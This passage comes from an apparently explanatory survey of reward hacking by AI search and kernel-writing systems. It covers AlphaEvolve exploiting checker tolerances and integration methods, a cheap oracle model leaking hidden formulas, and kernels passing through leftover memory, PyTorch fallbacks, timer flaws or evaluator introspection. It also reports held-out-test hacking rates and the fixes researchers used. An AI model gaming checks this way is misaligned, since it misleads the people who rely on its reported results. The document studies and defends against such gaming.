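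TTT-Discover's other record concerns Erdős's minimum overlap problem. The numbers from 1 to 2n are split into two sets A and B of equal size. For each whole number k, some number of pairs, with a from A and b from B, have the difference a − b = k. The aim is to make the largest of these counts as small as possible, and the unknown constant is the limit of this minimum divided by n as n grows. Here too the candidate is a step function, which describes how densely A fills each part of the range. By a theorem of Swinnerton-Dyer, any such function with values between 0 and 1 and the right integral gives a valid upper bound on the constant, so there is no need to construct the sets. A density of one half throughout the range gives an upper bound of 0.5.

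Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared these results with earlier records and with 25,600 independent samples from the same model, gpt-oss-120b.

| Problem | Best human result | Best AlphaEvolve result | 25,600 independent samples | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50317 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
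| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |

The first two results in the last column were the best published bounds when the paper appeared in 2026. On the minimum overlap problem, TTT-Discover's improvement over AlphaEvolve was 16 times AlphaEvolve's improvement over the human record. Independent sampling also beat AlphaEvolve there, so training was not needed for much of that lead. On the first autocorrelation inequality, sampling did not match the human record. TTT-Discover set no record on the second inequality, which concerns how closely f∗f can resemble a flat-topped block. Davide Torlo's expert review covers both records.

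### Tests at finitely many points

For functions other than step functions, testing at finitely many points can miss large violations between them. Suppose a function must be nonnegative between 0 and 1, and the checker tests it at 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on. The function cos(2πNx) equals 1 at all of these points, but it is negative on half of the interval and reaches −1 midway between them. A checker that estimates the function's integral by averaging its values at these points would get 1, but the true integral is 0.

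Halving the spacing catches this function but still lets cos(4πNx) pass. Random test points are harder to evade, since 20 of them would all miss the negative half of the cosine only about once in a million tries. But a function that is negative on one part in 100,000 of the interval would pass 20 random points 99.98% of the time.

A limit on the slope lets the checker prove that a function is nonnegative everywhere from its values at the test points. If the slope never exceeds L in size, the function can fall by at most L/(2N) between a test point and the midpoint of the next gap, so a value of at least L/(2N) at every test point is enough. For cos(2πNx), L is 2πN and L/(2N) is π, so the checker rejects the function because its value at the test points is only 1. The checker also rejects some valid functions that come close to zero.

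Georgiev and colleagues list discrete tests of positivity among the sources of what they call a "cheating phenomenon". Their most detailed account of a numerical loophole comes from the first problem they attempted, which asks how much a function must overlap with shifted copies of itself. The score for a function f is its smallest overlap with a copy of itself across shifts from 0 to 1, divided by the square of the integral of |f|. The best possible score is between 0.37 and 0.411.

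Georgiev and colleagues had not yet thought of search mode, so the language model wrote each function directly, with no restriction on its form. The checker estimated the integrals numerically. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve "always eventually" found a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and scored impossibly high. If they tried the problem again, they would allow only bounded step functions with a fixed step size. They did not test this fix on the same problem, but step functions had worked on the other inequalities of this family, where AlphaEvolve improved every earlier bound.

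Rounding can create a similar gap when the correct answer depends on whether a curve touches zero or crosses it. Another of their problems is to find how early a function and its Fourier transform can both stop being negative. The candidates are polynomials multiplied by a bell curve, and AlphaEvolve chose the positions of their double roots. At a double root, the curve touches zero without crossing it. For example, (x − r)² touches zero at r and is never negative, but (x − r)² − 10⁻¹⁶ is negative on a stretch about 0.00000002 wide. Ordinary floating-point numbers carry about 16 significant digits, so rounding can hide the difference. If the curve does cross, its last sign change may be far from where the checker places it, and the claimed bound is false.

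For this problem, Georgiev and colleagues wrote a fast floating-point checker, which they call leaky, and a slower one that computes with exact fractions. They describe the trade-off but do not count how many candidates passed the fast checker and failed the exact one. In another problem, about the size of polynomials on the unit circle, they sampled the circle at a moderate number of points during the search and rechecked the finished polynomials on a finer mesh. Rechecking at the end protects the published result, but by then the search may have used most of its budget improving candidates that the coarser check had wrongly accepted.

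### Valid graphs with an impossible score

One of the clearest episodes, which did not involve rounding or sampling, came from a problem about graphs. The problem asks for the smallest share of all possible triangles that a large graph must contain if it contains a given share ρ of all possible edges. Alexander Razborov had already found the exact answer for every ρ, and Georgiev and colleagues wanted to see whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover the curve of these minimums.

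Each candidate was a set of 100 lists of numbers, each describing a limit of large graphs. The checker computed the edge density and triangle density for each list, plotted the 100 points and joined neighbouring points with straight lines. The score, to be minimised, was the area under these lines. The score soon fell below the area under Razborov's curve, which is impossible for a correct answer.

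The individual points were all valid, but the error came from joining them with straight lines. Between certain densities the true curve bulges upwards, so a line joining two points on it passes below it. A graph with half of all possible edges can avoid triangles entirely, and one with two thirds must have at least 2/9 of all possible triangles. At a density of 7/12, the straight line between these points gives 0.111, but Razborov's formula gives a minimum of 0.119, so no graph with that many edges has as few triangles as the line implies. The search had placed its points where the straight lines cut off as much of the bulge as possible.

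The true curve never falls as ρ grows, and its slope never exceeds 3. The repaired checker uses both facts. From each point, it draws a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right, and the true curve lies below all of these lines. In the example above, the two points now give 0.222 at a density of 7/12. This is far too high, but no choice of points can push the estimate below the true curve. Adding more points brings the estimate down towards the true value. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

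To make the task harder, Georgiev and colleagues had told AlphaEvolve only to find 100 lists of real numbers, and not what the lists were for. With only the score to go by, AlphaEvolve could not distinguish exploiting the straight lines from solving the problem.

### An informant that gave the answer away

In another experiment, the evolved programs had to guess hidden mathematical functions. A correct guess earned 1,000 units. A program could spend 1 unit to learn the function's value at a point, or 10 units to ask a question of an "oracle", a language model that knew the function and had instructions never to reveal it. The game ended after five wrong guesses.

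At first the programs sent the oracle sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Georgiev and colleagues scored each program on about a hundred hidden functions, which took hundreds of calls to the oracle, so they could afford only a very cheap model as the oracle. When a question was phrased in a certain way, this model sometimes repeated the hidden formula in its answer. From then on, the best programs were those that got the formula out of the oracle fastest.

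The final check was accurate, since the programs named the right functions. Testing them on new hidden functions would not have exposed the leak either, because it worked for any function. Finding it required reading the conversations, or at least the programs.

Georgiev and colleagues then restricted the oracle to "yes" and "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". This stopped the leak, but the cheap model still often got hard questions wrong. The resulting programs beat versions that could not consult a language model, though they were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

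### Why these episodes give no rate

The count of three problems in 67 is not a reliable measure of how often cheating occurred. The researchers report that it occurred every time on the overlap problem if the search ran long enough. On many other problems, they had closed the obvious gaps before the search began. The count also does not show how many of the thousands of candidates in each search were false.

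Researchers noticed the faults with the irregular functions and the triangle densities because the results beat a proved limit. On the overlap problem, a false score of 0.39 would have fallen between the best known construction and the proved limit, where a real discovery would also fall. Published cases therefore overrepresent cheats whose scores beat a proved limit, and a modest false record on an open problem is more likely to go unnoticed.

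A surprising result can also be right. In one problem about polynomials whose roots add up to zero, Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly which pairs of constants made an inequality true. They asked AlphaEvolve to confirm this by finding a counterexample for every other pair. It found no counterexample for some of those pairs, which looked like a failure of the search. When the researchers examined its best polynomials, they realised they had overlooked a consequence of the roots adding up to zero. For polynomials of degree 5, one of the constants could be 0.543 instead of 0.6. Another mathematician, Tang, later proved the corrected inequalities.

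### Making errors count against the candidate

The repaired triangle score can overestimate the area but never underestimate it. Several other checkers use the same idea, so any error in the calculation lowers the candidate's score.

One example is a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest solid that can pass through a corridor with two turns in different planes. AlphaEvolve proposed a path, and the checker computed the largest solid that could follow it. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of intersections, so Georgiev and colleagues divided space into small cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. They estimate the volume of the best sofa at 1.84 but claim only 1.81 as a rigorous lower bound, which still exceeds their estimates of 1.74 and 1.77 for the two earlier designs.

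Another way is to reject any candidate that is too close to a borderline case. The "happy ending" problem is to find how many points can be placed in the plane without any k of them forming the corners of a convex polygon. If three points lie almost on a line, rounding can determine whether a polygon counts as convex. The checker therefore gave a score of minus infinity whenever two points nearly coincided or three points formed too thin a triangle. In a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another, numerical errors could let an invalid arrangement of nearly parallel cylinders pass, so the checker required all the contacts to lie inside a cube with sides of 100.

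A graded penalty can also discourage reward hacking. One problem asks for polygons whose corners each have several other corners at equal distances. Crowding some corners together makes their distances almost equal without solving the problem. Georgiev and colleagues therefore divided the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side, which penalized crowding.

These safeguards can all exclude good candidates. The clearest example is a problem about points and lines, where the score counts how often a point lies exactly on a line. Floating-point arithmetic cannot determine this, so Georgiev and colleagues allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This made the count exact, but some arrangements cannot be built from such points and lines, so the search could never find them.

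### Tolerances and the packing of circles

Most numerical checkers allow a small error, called a tolerance, so that rounding does not disqualify a correct candidate. The tolerance also makes errors count in the candidate's favour. Whether this matters depends on the size of the effect relative to the margin of the claimed record.

Packing circles into a square is a popular test for these systems, and their scores differ by tiny margins. The task is to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) presented an open-source system in the style of AlphaEvolve and reported a new record after only 150 candidate programs. TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve, which combines evolutionary search with training, also attempted the problem. Yuksekgonul and colleagues list the scores side by side.

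| System | Sum of radii, 26 circles | Sum of radii, 32 circles |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, first paper | 2.635862 | 2.937944 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 2.635982 | – |
| AlphaEvolve, later paper | 2.635983 | 2.939572 |
| ThetaEvolve | 2.635983 | – |
| TTT-Discover | 2.635983 | 2.939572 |

If a checker accepts overlaps of up to one millionth, both between circles and across the edge of the square, a program can start from an exact packing, add half a millionth to every radius and still pass. With 26 circles, this increases the sum of the radii by 0.000013, which is 13 times the difference between ShinkaEvolve's score and the three scores just above it. Even a tolerance of one ten-millionth would cover that difference. These four results can therefore be ranked only if all of them pass the same strict check.

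ShinkaEvolve's lead over AlphaEvolve's first result is much safer. Any packing that passes with a tolerance of one millionth can be made exact in two steps. Subtracting half a millionth from each radius removes all overlaps between circles. The circles may still stick out of the square by half a millionth on each side, and shrinking the whole packing by a factor of about 1.000001 makes them fit. Together, the two steps lower the score by at most 0.000016. ShinkaEvolve's score would fall to about 2.635966, still above AlphaEvolve's 2.635862. A tolerance could explain the whole lead only if it were nearly eight millionths.

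Even so, the lead is weak evidence of which system searches better. Georgiev and colleagues explain that earlier records were quoted to three decimal places, so the first AlphaEvolve paper gave a simplified packing with truncated values, just precise enough to improve the third decimal. Others then refined it, and a brief new run of AlphaEvolve beat those refinements. Georgiev and colleagues remark that further gains depend largely on how much computing people are willing to use.

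Circle packings can be checked exactly, without a tolerance. If a program writes the centres and radii as fractions, the checker can compare the squared distance between two centres with the square of the sum of their radii. Comparing squares avoids square roots, so both values are fractions and the comparison is exact.

Other problems do need one, because their exact solutions may involve numbers that can't be written as short decimals. The kissing problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. It first reduced the total overlap to less than about 10⁻²⁰, and a mathematical argument then proved that an exact arrangement exists.

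The same paper has weaker evidence for its new spherical designs. A spherical design is a finite set of points on a sphere for which the average of every polynomial up to a certain degree over the points equals its average over the whole sphere. The checker accepted any set with an error below 10⁻⁸, and AlphaEvolve found smaller sets than any in the literature for degrees 19 and 21. A set is a design if its error is exactly zero, but an error of 10⁻⁹ does not prove that an exact design exists nearby. Georgiev and colleagues call these sets high-precision candidates and leave the proof to future work.

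A search does not always exploit a checker's tolerance. In the block-stacking puzzle, the goal is to stack identical blocks so that they extend as far as possible over the edge of a table without falling. The checker required slightly more than stability at the table's edge but allowed a small error between the blocks. A program could have gained extra overhang, about 1.3 times the tolerance for a stack of five blocks, by placing the blocks slightly too far out. Instead, AlphaEvolve produced the textbook solution and moved the whole stack back by twice the tolerance to satisfy the stricter condition at the edge. The program refers to the checker's tolerance by name, so the checker's details clearly shaped the answer, although they did no harm here.

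### Correct scores on too few cases

Sometimes the goal is a rule that works for every size of a problem, but a checker can test only some sizes. Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles needed to leave exactly one uncovered square in every row and column of an n × n grid. A simple construction uses 2n − 2 tiles. When n is a perfect square, the minimum is n + 2√n − 3, so a 36 × 36 grid needs 45 tiles, while the simple construction uses 70.

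Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a tiling program that works for every n, but scored it only on perfect squares. The program found the best tiling for every perfect square, but the quality of its tilings was erratic for other values of n. In this case the missing tests were easy to add afterwards, and running the program on all values of n immediately revealed the problem.

Extra tests may not help when the claim is about what happens as n grows without limit. In one such problem, the aim is to find a set of N numbers modulo a prime p, with N about the square root of p, that has few different sums and few different products. Known constructions keep both counts to about N^1.5. For primes near a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better, and the checker counted their sums and products correctly.

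Georgiev and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the exponent had not really improved. The construction resembled an older one for whole numbers, whose advantage shrinks in proportion to 1/log log N. Log log N grows extremely slowly, from about 2.3 at the sizes tested to only 5.4 at N = 10¹⁰⁰. No computer could test sets large enough for the advantage to disappear, and only a mathematical analysis of the construction showed that it would.

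## Case reports from kernel and program optimisation

A kernel must be fast and give the right output for every input. Checkers test correctness on a few sample inputs and measure speed with a timer. Kernels that are wrong or slow can still pass, and several teams that train or prompt models to write kernels have described such cases in detail.

### How a checker scores a kernel

Most of these reports use KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks from researchers at Stanford. Each task is a short program in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and the model must write a kernel that does the same job faster. The kernels are usually in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. Level 1 tasks consist of one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. Level 2 tasks chain several together, so a kernel can save time by fusing them, which means doing them in one pass without writing intermediate results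 to memory.

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained an open model, QwQ-32B, on 180 of these tasks. Their checker compiles each kernel, runs it on random inputs and compares its output with that of the PyTorch program. If the outputs agree, the checker times the kernel and gives it the score

S = 0.3 + T_PyTorch / T_kernel

where each T is a runtime. A kernel that fails to compile, crashes or gives a wrong output scores zero. A correct kernel scores 1.3 if it matches PyTorch's speed and 0.8 if it is half as fast.

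In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5 in a similar way to write kernels in Triton, a Python-based language for GPUs. An output passes if every entry is within 0.001 of the reference. The checker then runs the kernel three times to warm up the hardware, times 100 more runs and takes the median. The reward levels off as the speedup grows. The reward for a correct kernel is about 0.55 at the speed of PyTorch's compiler, 0.77 at twice that speed, and never more than 1.

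### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models translated PyTorch programs into CUDA kernels and an evolutionary search then looked for faster versions. According to Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company claimed that its kernels sped up common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times and were up to five times as fast as existing CUDA kernels. It released more than 17,000 kernels. It had already discarded some early results because the system had "cheated" by reusing the output of an earlier PyTorch run.

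Because the kernels were public, others could test them. One user measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speedup, as TechCrunch (2025) reported in *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI blamed a subtle error in Sakana's code.

Sakana AI admitted the problem within days. In a statement that Halfacree reproduces, the company said that a memory flaw in its evaluation code had let the system skip the correctness check for some kernels, and that the system had also exploited weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised and promised to revise the paper and its results. It credited readers, including a user called main_horse, with exposing the cheating, according to a copy of the statement in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*. Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the gain was "closer to the 10% to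 100% level" in preliminary results, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

The company's later figures fit that estimate. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran Sakana's search on the 200 tasks in KernelBench's first two levels and got an average speedup of 3.13. When they left out the tasks they considered contaminated, the average fell to 1.49. They also built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel with several input settings and starting states and measures its runtime in more than one way. The best kernels there ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch. Sakana AI's web page for the original announcement now carries this paper's title and abstract, without the 10-to-100-fold claim.

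Cheating accounts for only part of the fall from 3.13 to 1.49. Of the 88 tasks listed as contaminated, 62 are there only because the PyTorch program was judged inefficient, and Lange and colleagues left that judgement to a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A kernel can achieve a real speedup over an inefficient program without cheating, but that speedup reflects the program's inefficiency more than the kernel's quality.

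### Correct outputs without the computation

A kernel can pass a comparison of outputs without computing the output itself. Baronio and colleagues found that KernelBench's checker ran the PyTorch program immediately before the new kernel. The kernel's output then reused the memory that still held PyTorch's correct answer, so a kernel that correctly computed only part of the output could pass. *KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's description of a revision of the benchmark, confirms that even a kernel that did nothing could pass.

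Baronio and colleagues closed this gap by running the new kernel before the PyTorch program, which added no work to the check. Testing on more random inputs would not have closed it, because the PyTorch program would have left the right answer behind each time.

Some tasks need hardly any computation. One Level 2 task performs a computationally intensive three-dimensional convolution, averages the result over all channels and then applies a softmax to the single channel that remains. A softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, so a list with one entry always gives 1, whatever the convolution produced. A search by Lange and colleagues found a kernel that fills the output with the resulting constant and runs 124 times as fast as PyTorch. The constant is correct for every input, so no choice of test inputs could detect this kernel. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence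 Lab repaired such tasks so that their outputs vary with the inputs.

The outputs of a softmax over a long list can be so small that a checker accepts a kernel that writes only zeros. With 10,000 inputs from a standard normal distribution, the largest output is typically about 0.003, so an all-zeros kernel would pass a checker with a tolerance of 0.01. For this reason, Lange and colleagues excluded tasks whose outputs all lie between −0.01 and 0.01.

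### Correct outputs from the old code

A model's submission may contain PyTorch code as well as a kernel, so PyTorch may be doing the computation instead of the kernel. Baronio and colleagues saw this often when they trained smaller models, such as a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. These models copied the PyTorch program, inherited its code, or wrote a faulty kernel with code that fell back on PyTorch if the kernel failed.

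The scoring rule encouraged copying. A copy runs at PyTorch's speed and scores 1.3, while a genuine kernel has to be correct and at least as fast to match that score. Even after training, and with eight rounds of revision per attempt, the larger model averaged only 0.40 times PyTorch's speed, counting failures as zero. Baronio and colleagues add that when a model is too weak to write correct kernels, copies may be the only answers with a positive reward, and GRPO then reinforces them strongly.

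Switching to QwQ-32B helped but did not end the problem. On Level 2 tasks, the stronger model wrote kernels for the simple operations and left the convolution, the part most worth speeding up, to PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues responded by checking the program's text and giving a score of zero to any program that uses PyTorch's ready-made neural-network operations, the Python keywords for handling errors, or the keyword "pass", which marks an empty block of code. These checks can reject a legitimate program, but that matters little here because a model can easily learn to write kernels without these keywords.

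Tehrani and colleagues list six kinds of hack they found while training GPT-5. In all six, PyTorch produces the output, so the output would pass further tests. One of their two defences is a program that starts from the code's entry point, follows every name it finds there, and requires at least one of them to lead to a new kernel. The last column of the table is inferred from that description.

| Hack | What the submitted program does | Would following names catch it? |
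|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls the PyTorch operation directly | Yes, if it contains no other kernel |
| Identity kernel | Lets PyTorch do the work, then copies the result with a new kernel | No |
| No-op kernel | Uses new kernels only to add zero or multiply by one | No |
| Unused output | Runs a new kernel and throws away its result | No |
| Ghost optimisation | Puts the new kernel in a branch that never runs | No |
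| Forgotten kernel | Defines a new kernel but never calls it | Yes |

The second defence has to catch the other four. GPT-5 itself reads each program with a list of known hacks and may also report one that isn't on the list. A section below on stronger checkers covers how well such detectors work, including the one in Dr. Kernel, another project that trains a model to write kernels. With both defences in place, training raised the share of KernelBench tasks that GPT-5 solved in one attempt from 43.7% to 77.0%. The share of tasks on which its kernel beat PyTorch's compiler rose less, from 14.8% to 21.8%.

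None of these reports measures how often a search hacks its reward. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* and other studies with held-out tests address that question.

### Inputs that the checker never tried

KernelBench tests each kernel on inputs of one fixed size, so a kernel can pass even if it works only for that size. Some of the fastest kernels depend on the size being fixed. In one of Kevin's examples, a kernel ran 1.19 times as fast as PyTorch until the model hard-coded the convolution's filter size. The compiler could then unroll the inner loops, and the speedup rose to 1.93. Hard-coding is legitimate for a network whose filter size never changes, but Baronio and colleagues warn that their measured speedups hold only for the tested sizes on one type of GPU.

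Lange and colleagues tested some of their kernels on new input sizes. Kernels for two simple operations lost speed, while those for a larger block from an image-recognition network kept their speed advantage. The test measured speed, but a kernel can also give wrong answers at sizes on which it has not been tested.

One of their published kernels, for example, multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, by a full matrix. The PyTorch program writes out all the zeros and does the full multiplication. The kernel only multiplies each row by one diagonal entry, which makes it 51 times as fast. This method works for matrices of any size, but the code fails when the width of the matrix is not a multiple of 128. The kernel processes columns in blocks of 128, and the surplus threads write zeros where the next row begins. A test at a second width could have revealed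 this. The fault is probably an ordinary bug and not a hack, since a simple boundary check would fix it and should hardly slow the kernel down.

The values of the inputs matter as well as their size. A numerically stable softmax kernel subtracts the largest input from every input before taking exponentials, because the exponential of a large number overflows. Skipping the subtraction saves work, and in 32-bit arithmetic the answers stay correct until an input exceeds about 89, which never happens in practice with the standard normal inputs that KernelBench uses by default. Unlike the boundary error, this fault would meet the test for hacking, because fixing it would slow the kernel.

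The revised KernelBench lets users draw inputs from several other distributions, including the log-normal. About four in a million log-normal values exceed 89, so a test on a tensor with tens of millions of entries would almost certainly expose the shortcut. But the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab kept the old distribution as the default, so users have to choose a wider one themselves.

### What the timer missed

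A GPU runs tasks from queues, called streams, while the main program continues. If the timer stops before the GPU has finished, or measures one stream while the kernel runs on another, it records too short a time. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists this among the common hacks on KernelBench. The output is complete by the time the checker reads it, so the comparison with PyTorch doesn't detect the hack.

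Even an accurate timer can also give misleading results when a task is too small. Starting a kernel takes roughly the same time whatever the kernel does. If starting takes 0.010 milliseconds and the computation takes 0.003, halving the computation time makes the whole run only 13% faster, and a program that merely starts fewer kernels can show a much larger speedup. One KernelBench task originally took 0.013 milliseconds. The laboratory enlarged it until it took about 7 milliseconds, and brought most other tasks into the range of 1 to 15 milliseconds. Kevin's training tasks needed the same correction.

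Some timing errors make a kernel appear faster than the hardware allows. The laboratory gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. The standard method needs about 137 billion operations, and the GPU can perform at most 990 trillion per second, so the multiplication takes at least 0.14 milliseconds. Moving the matrices to and from memory takes at least 0.03 milliseconds. The larger figure is the minimum runtime, and a kernel that appears to run faster has probably skipped work or exploited a flaw in the timing.

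This limit misses smaller cheats. If the fastest correct kernel takes 0.20 milliseconds, one that computes only three quarters of the output might take 0.15 and stay within the limit. The limit can also flag valid kernels, because it assumes a particular method. For the diagonal matrix above, a limit based on the full multiplication would make the kernel's speed look impossible, even though its shortcut is mathematically valid. The operation count should come from the least work that the task requires, but for many tasks that minimum is unknown.

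### CloudCast and a ceiling drawn from past scores

Where no physical limit is available, researchers can draw a ceiling from earlier results. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, did this for CloudCast, a task in which a program must plan data transfers between cloud providers as cheaply as possible. The score is

1 / (1 + cost in dollars)

and the search used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to write the programs. Honest programs reached at most about 0.010, which corresponds to a cost of $99.

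Sakarvadia and colleagues read the programs and found that some searched the running process for the evaluator's own functions, to score different plans and keep the best, instead of planning the transfers from the information provided. Such programs typically scored above 0.015, which corresponds to a cost of less than about $66, so the researchers discarded every program above that score.

The filter is easy to apply and removes the hacks with the largest gains. But a program that used the oracle and scored 0.012 would pass, and would look better than every honest result. The filter could also discard a real discovery. If the evaluator calculated the cost of the hacked programs' plans correctly, plans that cost less than $66 exist, and a program might find one without hacking. Reading every program above the threshold before discarding it would guard against this. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence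 Lab recommends the same for high-scoring kernels, even after all the automatic checks.

Sakarvadia and colleagues applied the filter after the search, so hacked programs could already have influenced the search. Twelve of the search methods they compared keep the 15 best programs and build new prompts from them, so a hacked program with a top score would stay among them and use up part of the budget. Running each program in a separate process and giving the evaluator only the finished plan would have addressed the cause of the hacking.

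A ceiling based on past scores is poorly suited to a search for records, because a record must exceed every past score. CloudCast's threshold was 1.5 times the best honest score. If the same rule were applied to the TriMul competition, with the best human entry on each GPU as the reference, it would keep TTT-Discover's kernel on the Nvidia H100, which was 1.18 times as fast as the reference. It would discard the kernels on the Nvidia A100 and AMD MI300X, which were 2.06 and 1.62 times as fast. The A100 time comes from the competition's official leaderboard.

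### Half precision, and where optimisation ends

The TriMul kernels followed the rules, but part of their speed comes from a property that the tests did not fully cover. They use half precision (16 bits) for intermediate values, or activations, which halves the memory traffic for those values compared with 32 bits. Memory traffic was the main bottleneck. The competition's organisers, Matej Sirovatka, Alex Zhang and Mark Saroufim, called this "fully aligned" with the problem and its tolerances, despite the warning about instability mentioned in the first section.

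The organisers did not say how the instability would arise, but half precision could cause it in two ways. The format keeps about three significant digits, so small rounding errors can build up when a network applies the operation many times. It also cannot represent numbers above 65,504, so larger activations overflow. A test of the kernel on its own, with inputs of moderate size, would show neither effect.

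Half precision resembles the softmax shortcut under the repair test, because returning to 32 bits would slow the kernels down. Unlike the shortcut, however, it meets the stated requirement, since the competition published its tolerances in advance and they allowed this much error. The organisers also describe the overall strategy, including the lower precision, as similar to that of the best human entries but better executed. It remains uncertain whether the tolerances are strict enough for a real protein model.

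Whether calling existing code counts as cheating also depends on the purpose of the test. The TriMul kernels call cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of optimised routines, for the large matrix multiplication. The organisers treat this as good engineering, since cuBLAS is hard to beat. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists the same practice as a hack on KernelBench. The competition was meant to find the fastest TriMul by any permitted means, while KernelBench is meant to measure whether a model can write kernels itself.

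The two kernels that Lange and colleagues present as cheating are open to the same question. A 51-fold speedup of the diagonal-matrix program would be useful to anyone who actually ran that program, once the kernel's boundary error was fixed. Even the constant output is a valid simplification of the program as written. But neither result supports Sakana AI's initial claim that its system could speed up ordinary machine-learning code 10 to 100 times, because few engineers would write such wasteful programs. The leftover-memory hack can't be defended in the same way, because outside the checker no earlier run would have left the right answer in memory, and the kernel's output would be wrong.

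A further test could settle the question about half precision by running the TriMul kernels inside the complete protein model, on both short and long proteins, and comparing the predicted structures with those from a 32-bit version.

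## Measurements of reward hacking with held-out tests

To measure how often a search hacks its reward, researchers need a second score that the search has not optimised. Usually, an agent (a language model that repeatedly writes, runs and revises code) improves its programs against a visible test, and the researchers then score the same programs on a held-out test. A program counts as reward hacking if its score improves on the visible test but not on the held-out test.

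This rule counts both deliberate exploits, such as a program that stores the expected answers, and ordinary overfitting, where the search has tuned a legitimate program too closely to the visible cases, as hacking. It also counts timing noise. Suppose 100 versions of a kernel all run at exactly the speed of the original, but each timing has a small random error. The search keeps the version with the fastest measured time, so it almost always reports a speedup. A fresh timing on the hidden test is slower than the original about half the time, so the hacking rate would be about 50% even though none of the kernels contained an exploit.

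The rule also misses any exploit that works on both tests, such as the oracle leak in the guessing game.

### Kernels and contest problems

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* applied this design to two benchmarks. The study comes from Weco AI, a company that builds AI research agents. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reprints the study in full as its previous version.

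The first benchmark has 43 tasks from KernelBench, including activation functions, normalisation layers and attention. The visible score is the kernel's speedup when run alone. For the hidden score, the researchers put the kernel into a complete model and measured how fast the model trained. A run counts as hacking if the visible speedup is above 1 and the hidden speedup is 1 or less, or if the training run fails. The second benchmark has ten problems from ALE-Bench, which draws on programming contests in scheduling, packing and similar subjects. Its visible score comes from a few test cases, and its hidden score comes from the full private set.

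Three models attempted every task in five configurations, with three 100-step runs per combination, for a total of 2,385 runs. In the baseline configuration, the agent searched only for higher visible scores.

| Model | Hacking rate on KernelBench, baseline | Hacking rate on ALE-Bench, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% ± 0.8 | 43.3% ± 19.3 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% ± 4.1 | 55.7% ± 5.8 |
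| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% ± 3.1 | 33.3% ± 13.1 |

Across all configurations, the rates were 73.8% on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench. GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate on kernels but the largest average difference between visible and hidden gains.

The kernel rate is well above the 50% in the noise example, so random timing errors probably don't account for all of it. But a legitimate kernel can also fail the hidden test. If an operation takes 2% of the training time and a new kernel runs it 1.5 times as fast, the whole model trains only 0.7% faster. With a typical timing error of 1%, the hidden test would record no gain about a quarter of the time. Zhao and colleagues also list disabling gradients among the exploits. A kernel without gradients is useless for training but may work well in a finished model, so whether it is a hack depends on what the agent was asked to write.

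The figures rose during the search, from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The abstract calls them hacking rates, but the body of the paper describes them as the gap between success rates on the visible and hidden tests. If some tasks improve only on the hidden test, they offset some of the hacks and make the gap smaller than the hacking rate. That could be why 57.8% is so far below the 73.8% for KernelBench as a whole.

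Zhao and colleagues suggest that the early steps find most of the legitimate improvements and that later steps increasingly select exploits. A simpler possible explanation is that longer searches find visible gains on more tasks, and a task can't count as hacked until the search finds one. If 35% of tasks had a visible gain after 10 steps and 77% after 100, and a quarter of those gains were real both times, the gap would still rise from 26% to 58%. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing what share of the visible gains was real at each step.

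### Asking the agent to check itself

The other four configurations added "retrospection". At certain points, the model reviewed the history of its search, including the code changes and scores, and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it found a problem, its warning went into later prompts. The tests and scoring stayed the same.

| When the model reviewed its search | Hacking rate on KernelBench | Hacking rate on ALE-Bench |
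|---|---|---|
| Never (baseline) | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After each step with probability 10% | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After each step with probability 15% | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After each step with probability 20% | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

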